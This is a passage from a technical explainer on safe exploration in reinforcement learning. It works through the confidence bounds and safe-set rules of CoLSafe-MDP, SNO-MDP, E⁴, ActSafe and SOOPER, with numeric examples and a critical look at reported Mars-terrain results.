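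A baseline can also become less safe. If the vehicle's threshold rises from 7 to 8.5, the budget falls from 3 to 1.5. Slow driving is still safe, but its slack drops from 2 to 0.5. An agent that keeps using the old figures in the mixing rule may run policies with an expected cost of up to 3, twice the new budget.

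## Certifying states one at a time

When every state must be safe, a baseline's slack can't offset a visit to an unsafe state. SUCBVI learns which states to avoid by entering them. To prevent any violation, an agent must certify that a state is safe before entering it.

Here each state s has a safety score g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a known threshold h.

### Why separate counts can't certify a new state

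Suppose a Mars rover keeps a separate average safety reading and visit count for each patch of ground. Readings from one patch then don't narrow the confidence interval for another.

A cleverer rule wouldn't help. Suppose two worlds differ only in one patch, which is safe in one world and unsafe in the other. Until the rover enters the patch, its readings follow the same distribution in both worlds, so it is equally likely to certify the patch in either. If it may certify the patch in at most 5% of runs when the patch is unsafe, the same limit applies when the patch is safe. The rover can therefore almost never leave the ground where it started, which is the most extreme form of self-confirming pessimism.

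Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that the problem is intractable without two further assumptions. The agent must start in a set of states already known to be safe, and the safety score must vary smoothly enough for a reading in one place to carry information about another. The usual form of smoothness is Lipschitz continuity:

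|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

With L = 0.08, the scores of two points one unit apart differ by at most 0.08.

### Kernel-weighted visit counts

CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm from September 2026, builds smoothness into the visit count itself. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* defines the count for a state s as

κ(s) = Σ K( (distance from s to the reading) / λ ),

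where the sum runs over all readings so far. The kernel K gives each reading a weight of at most 1, and readings further away than the bandwidth λ get a weight of zero. If a reading in the same cell has weight 1 and one in an adjacent cell has weight ½, four visits to a cell and six to its neighbours give the cell a count of 7. The estimated safety score is the average of the readings with the same weights.

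With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is always within this width of the truth:

width = Lλ + (σ/κ) √(1 + ν) √( 2 ln( (2S/δ) √(1 + ν) ) ).

Here S is the number of states, σ measures the noise in a single reading, and ν is the sum of the squared weights. The 2 in front of S is there because the formula covers both rewards and safety scores. The formula also holds at all time steps simultaneously, so unlike the Hoeffding widths used for thresholds, it needs no further union bound over visit counts.

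The noise term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of readings. The first term, Lλ, is a fixed bias because some readings come from up to λ away, where the true score may differ by as much as Lλ. More readings from the same places don't remove that difference.

The simulations used a grid of 400 cells with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 5%. Every reading within the bandwidth had weight 1, so κ and ν both equal the number of nearby readings. For ten readings, 2S/δ is 16,000 and the width is

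0.08 + 0.004 × √11 × √( 2 ln(16,000 √11) ) ≈ 0.08 + 0.062 = 0.142.

| Nearby readings | Fixed bias | Noise term | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | infinite |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.086 |

Sharing readings therefore helps early on and hurts later. The kernel in the simulations reached two cells in each direction. If cells are half a unit apart, each reading counts for 13 cells. One reading in each of those cells gives the middle cell a width of 0.134, compared with 0.253 if only its own reading counted and there were no bias. With ten readings in each cell, sharing gives 0.097 and separate counts give 0.062. The two methods give the same width at about four readings per cell. A bandwidth that starts wide and narrows as data accumulate could combine the advantages of both, and the paper names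 adaptive bandwidths as future work.

### The pessimistic set

The agent may move only within its pessimistic safe set. It adds a state s to this set if some state s′ already in the set satisfies

l(s′) − L × (distance between s and s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower end of the interval for s′. The safety proof follows directly. The true score of s′ is at least l(s′), and the score can't fall by more than L times the distance on the way to s. If every state in the old set is safe and the intervals hold, every new state is safe too.

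Suppose the average around a certified cell is 0.3 above the threshold. After ten nearby readings, the lower end is 0.158 above the threshold. Dividing by L gives a distance of 1.98 units, so cells up to three steps away in a straight line pass. After 100 readings, cells up to five steps away pass. Cells six steps away never pass, because the fixed bias limits the distance to 2.75 units.

A safe state is of little use if the agent can't get there or can't leave. A rover might slide into a sandy hollow, find level ground at the bottom and be unable to climb out. CoLSafe-MDP therefore applies two more tests, which it takes from earlier work:

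- **Reachability:** a single action must lead to the state from the current pessimistic set.
- **Returnability:** some path must lead from the state back to the current set, passing only through states that meet the safety condition.

The reachability test lets the set grow by only one step per update, even when cells five steps away pass the safety test. Returnability matters on terrain with one-way moves, but the experiments don't test it. The agent can reverse every move on their grids, so any cell that passes the reachability test also passes the returnability test.

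### The optimistic set and the order of exploration

The optimistic safe set uses the same rules with the upper end of each interval in place of the lower end. It contains states that the agent might still certify if the true scores are as high as the data allow. The agent looks for certified states that are one action away from an optimistic state that is not yet certified. It picks the certified state with the widest interval, travels there inside the pessimistic set, and takes more readings. It never enters a state merely because that state is in the optimistic set.

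As defined, CoLSafe-MDP's optimistic set rules out very little. A state without nearby readings has an infinite upper bound, and one such state in the set is enough for every state on the map to pass the optimistic safety condition. So in practice, the agent investigates the edge of its certified region, including the parts next to cliffs. This can waste readings but does not make the agent unsafe.

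Exploration ends when every interval in the pessimistic set has a half-width of at most a chosen level, which must be larger than Lλ. The agent then stays in the certified set and maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward. For a level of 0.1, 97 nearby readings per state are enough. If the whole 20 × 20 grid is safe, any two cells are at most 38 steps apart, and exploration takes at most 38 × 400 × 97, or about 1.5 million, steps by the proof's bound. The bound is loose because it counts each cell's readings separately, although neighbouring cells share some of them.

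The reward guarantee is loose too. The final policy's discounted reward is guaranteed to be within 2 × 0.1/(1 − γ) of the best in the safe space, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the allowed gap is 20, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. Unlimited data would reduce the allowed gap only to 16, because of the fixed bias.

### Results on the grid and on Mars terrain

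The experiments compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, Wachi and Sui's 2020 algorithm. On the 20 × 20 grid, with random rewards and safety scores, neither algorithm entered an unsafe cell, and their best rewards were similar. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but less computing time. Its running time stayed nearly constant between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

The second test used satellite elevation data for a 40 × 40 patch of Mars. Cells with slopes above 29 degrees, which made up a sixth of the patch, were unsafe.

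| Result on Mars terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward after exploration | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time spent maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The count of certified states can't be right as it stands. A 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, about 1,333 of them safe, so any method could certify at most about twice SNO-MDP's 674. The paper reports nearly three times 674. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops exploration once finding more safe states no longer seems useful, so it was partly designed to certify fewer states. The large difference in reward suggests that it stopped too early here.

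The Mars test also reused L = 0.08 from the artificial grid. The safety score was minus the tangent of the slope, so this value implies that the ground needs at least about seven units of distance to steepen from level to 29 degrees. That is a strong assumption for terrain around an impact crater. The rover had no violations on this patch, but it could have avoided the steep cells even if the assumption was false.

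For a real rover, the extra readings may matter more than the computing time, because saving ten seconds of computation is worth little if the rover has to drive for another hour. The case for CoLSafe-MDP is stronger when readings are easy to collect in large numbers, as with a robot that measures many times a second.

### SNO-MDP and Gaussian processes

SNO-MDP uses the same two safe sets and the same tests for reaching and leaving a state, but it gets its intervals from a Gaussian process. This statistical model treats the unknown safety score as a random smooth function. A kernel specifies how strongly the scores at two states are correlated. From some readings, the model computes a mean and a standard deviation for the score at every state, visited or not. The interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

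A Gaussian process needs a kernel that suits the terrain. Wachi and Sui assume that both L and a bound on the score's complexity, as measured by the kernel, are known. CoLSafe-MDP needs only L, which is easier to interpret than the complexity bound. The standard computation for a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of readings. CoLSafe-MDP stores three running totals per state (for the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights), and each new reading changes the totals only for states within the bandwidth.

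Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, SNO-MDP eventually certifies every state that an agent could safely learn about to a chosen accuracy. CoLSafe-MDP's guarantees cover safety, the end of exploration and the reward within the safe space, but not how many of the safe states it finds.

Certifying every state can waste time, however. SNO-MDP's early-stopping rule assigns pessimistic rewards to certified states and optimistic rewards to the rest of the optimistic set. If the best policy under these rewards still visits only certified states, the agent stops exploring. In Wachi and Sui's own Mars simulation, on a 40 × 30 grid with a limit of 25 degrees, the rule raised the reward from 49% to 78% of what an agent with full knowledge would earn. A version without the reward guarantee reached 81%. None of the methods they tested took an unsafe action, so the experiment is better evidence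 about reward than about safety. They also replaced the multiplier from their theorem with a fixed value of 2, which the safety proof doesn't cover.

### When the agent may skid

Both algorithms assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing random transitions whose probabilities the agent knows. Its examples include a rover skidding on unfamiliar ground and a household robot pushing objects around a pantry.

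Randomness makes both tests stricter. If a rover aims for one patch but has a 1% chance of sliding into the next, both patches must be safe and allow a return. To pass the return test, the agent needs an action that can't take it outside the set and has some chance of bringing it closer to certified ground. A skid may delay the return, but the agent can try again from wherever it lands. If every attempt has at least a 10% chance of success, the return takes at most ten attempts on average.

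The rule blocks any action that could take the agent into an uncertified state, even if the chance is one in a million. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues relax the return test. The agent may then get stuck before completing its task, although the method is still designed to keep it safe at every moment.

### E⁴: known states and an escape policy

An agent can also explore without assuming smoothness if a short stay in any state is tolerable. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) takes this approach, limiting the expected discounted cost from every point onwards instead of requiring each state to be safe.

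E⁴ calls a state known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and unknown until then. In known states it trusts its estimates, apart from a small allowance for error. In unknown states it assumes that every step has the highest possible cost and that transitions are the worst its data and prior knowledge allow. The agent then works in a cycle:

1. It follows an exploration policy through known states until it reaches an unknown one.
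2. It repeatedly takes whichever action it has tried least in the current state.
3. Before the worst-case cost of leaving would exceed the budget, it switches to an escape policy that leads back to known states.
4. It follows a low-cost policy among known states for a while, so that the next attempt is affordable.

In Bossens and Bishop's example, the total budget is 25 and no step costs more than 1. After a fairly costly trip through known states, about 17.5 remains for the unknown ones. With a discount factor of 0.98, that covers 21 steps at the highest cost. Getting back takes about 3 steps, which leaves 18 for trying actions. The low-cost phase that follows lasts 196 steps.

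The number of visits that makes a state known is of order

(S T G/ε)⁴ × V × ln(1/δ),

where T is the planning horizon, G is the largest possible discounted total of rewards or costs, V is the largest variance of a single reward or cost, and ε is the acceptable error. The fourth power arises because the proof needs the estimated transition probabilities to be accurate to within about (ε/(STG))². Errors shrink as one over the square root of the count, so the count has to grow as the square of that already squared ratio.

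The example has T = 196, G = 50 and ε = 1. With 20 states, V = ¼, δ = 5% and the hidden constant set to 1, a state becomes known after about 10²¹ visits, which would take about 35,000 years at a billion visits per second. Doubling the number of states or halving ε makes the count 16 times larger. The number of visits is polynomial in the size of the problem, but too large to be practical. A practical version would have to treat states as known after far fewer visits, and the proof would no longer guarantee that its estimates for those states are accurate enough.

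E⁴ limits how long the agent stays in unknown states, but it doesn't certify an unvisited state as safe in itself either. A time limit works for wear or energy use, which build up gradually, but not for falling off a cliff. If one step into an unknown state can use up the whole budget, the agent can't explore at all. The escape policy also depends on known states being close by, wherever the agent ends up.

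### When states never repeat

A robot arm or a car has continuous positions and speeds, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and a separate visit count for each state would almost always be zero or one. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaces these counts with the uncertainty of a learned model, which predicts the next state and estimates how wrong each prediction could be. The model is a Gaussian process in simple problems. In larger ones, it is a set of neural networks, and the uncertainty is measured by how much their predictions disagree. If the networks predict almost the same stopping distance on dry road but very different ones on ice, the agent treats ice as unfamiliar, much as if it had a low visit count there.

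ActSafe certifies whole policies instead of individual states. A policy is in the pessimistic set if its expected cost over an episode stays within budget under every model that fits the data. The agent picks the policy from this set that it expects to encounter the most uncertainty. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, which brings more policies into the set. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward.

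Yarden As and colleagues prove that every episode's policy is safe with high probability, given a safe initial set of policies and smooth dynamics. The number of exploration episodes their bound requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism incurred costs but later earned more reward. With neural networks and camera images, ActSafe greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Those experiments also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations did not count, because an untrained network cannot predict what is safe.

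A newer algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or old data. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 3 and a cost so far of 1.2, the agent may take an action if the estimate is 1.5 but not if it is 1.9.

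In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove that SOOPER is safe in every episode with high probability. They also bound the reward lost throughout learning, whereas ActSafe's reward guarantee applies only after exploration. They trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres. Over five runs, it stayed within its cost limit and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is stronger practical evidence than a grid simulation, but the limit applies to the expected total cost. Wendl and colleagues name high-probability constraints on particular states as an open problem for their approach.

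### What happens when the assumptions fail

CoLSafe-MDP's most fragile assumption is that the constant L is known. In the earlier example, with L = 0.08, ten readings with an average 0.3 above the threshold certified cells 1.5 units away. If the true L is 0.16, the bias is 0.16 and the score can fall by another 0.24 over that distance, so such a cell could be 0.16 below the threshold. Readings can't confirm that L is large enough, because there could be a narrow crevice between the places the rover has measured, but they can reveal that L is too small if two nearby places differ too much.

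At least one cell in the starting set must also exceed the threshold by a margin. With the parameters from the grid, the lower end is always at least 0.08 below the average, and the next cell may be another 0.04 lower. If the average is less than 0.12 above the threshold everywhere in the starting set, the agent can never certify a new cell, even with unlimited readings.

CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP also assume that the safety score doesn't change over time. Both intersect each new interval with all earlier ones, so that the safe set never shrinks. If loose sand later makes a slope dangerous, the old readings keep it certified.

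All of these methods take the threshold as given. If the agent instead samples a separate threshold for each state, it can subtract the threshold from the safety score, as in the correction to SPOT, and apply CoLSafe-MDP to the difference. But the difference must be smooth too. If the threshold varies as much as the score, L doubles to 0.16, and the agent needs an average margin of 0.24 instead of 0.12 to certify the next cell. Many real thresholds aren't smooth. A speed limit can drop sharply from one street to the next. A jump of 0.3 between cells half a unit apart would require an L of at least 0.6, and with L at 0.6 the fixed bias alone would be 0.6.

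A threshold that all states share is much easier to handle. The agent can pool its samples, as FlexDOME does, and use the pessimistic threshold in place of h. The safety scores then keep their original L.
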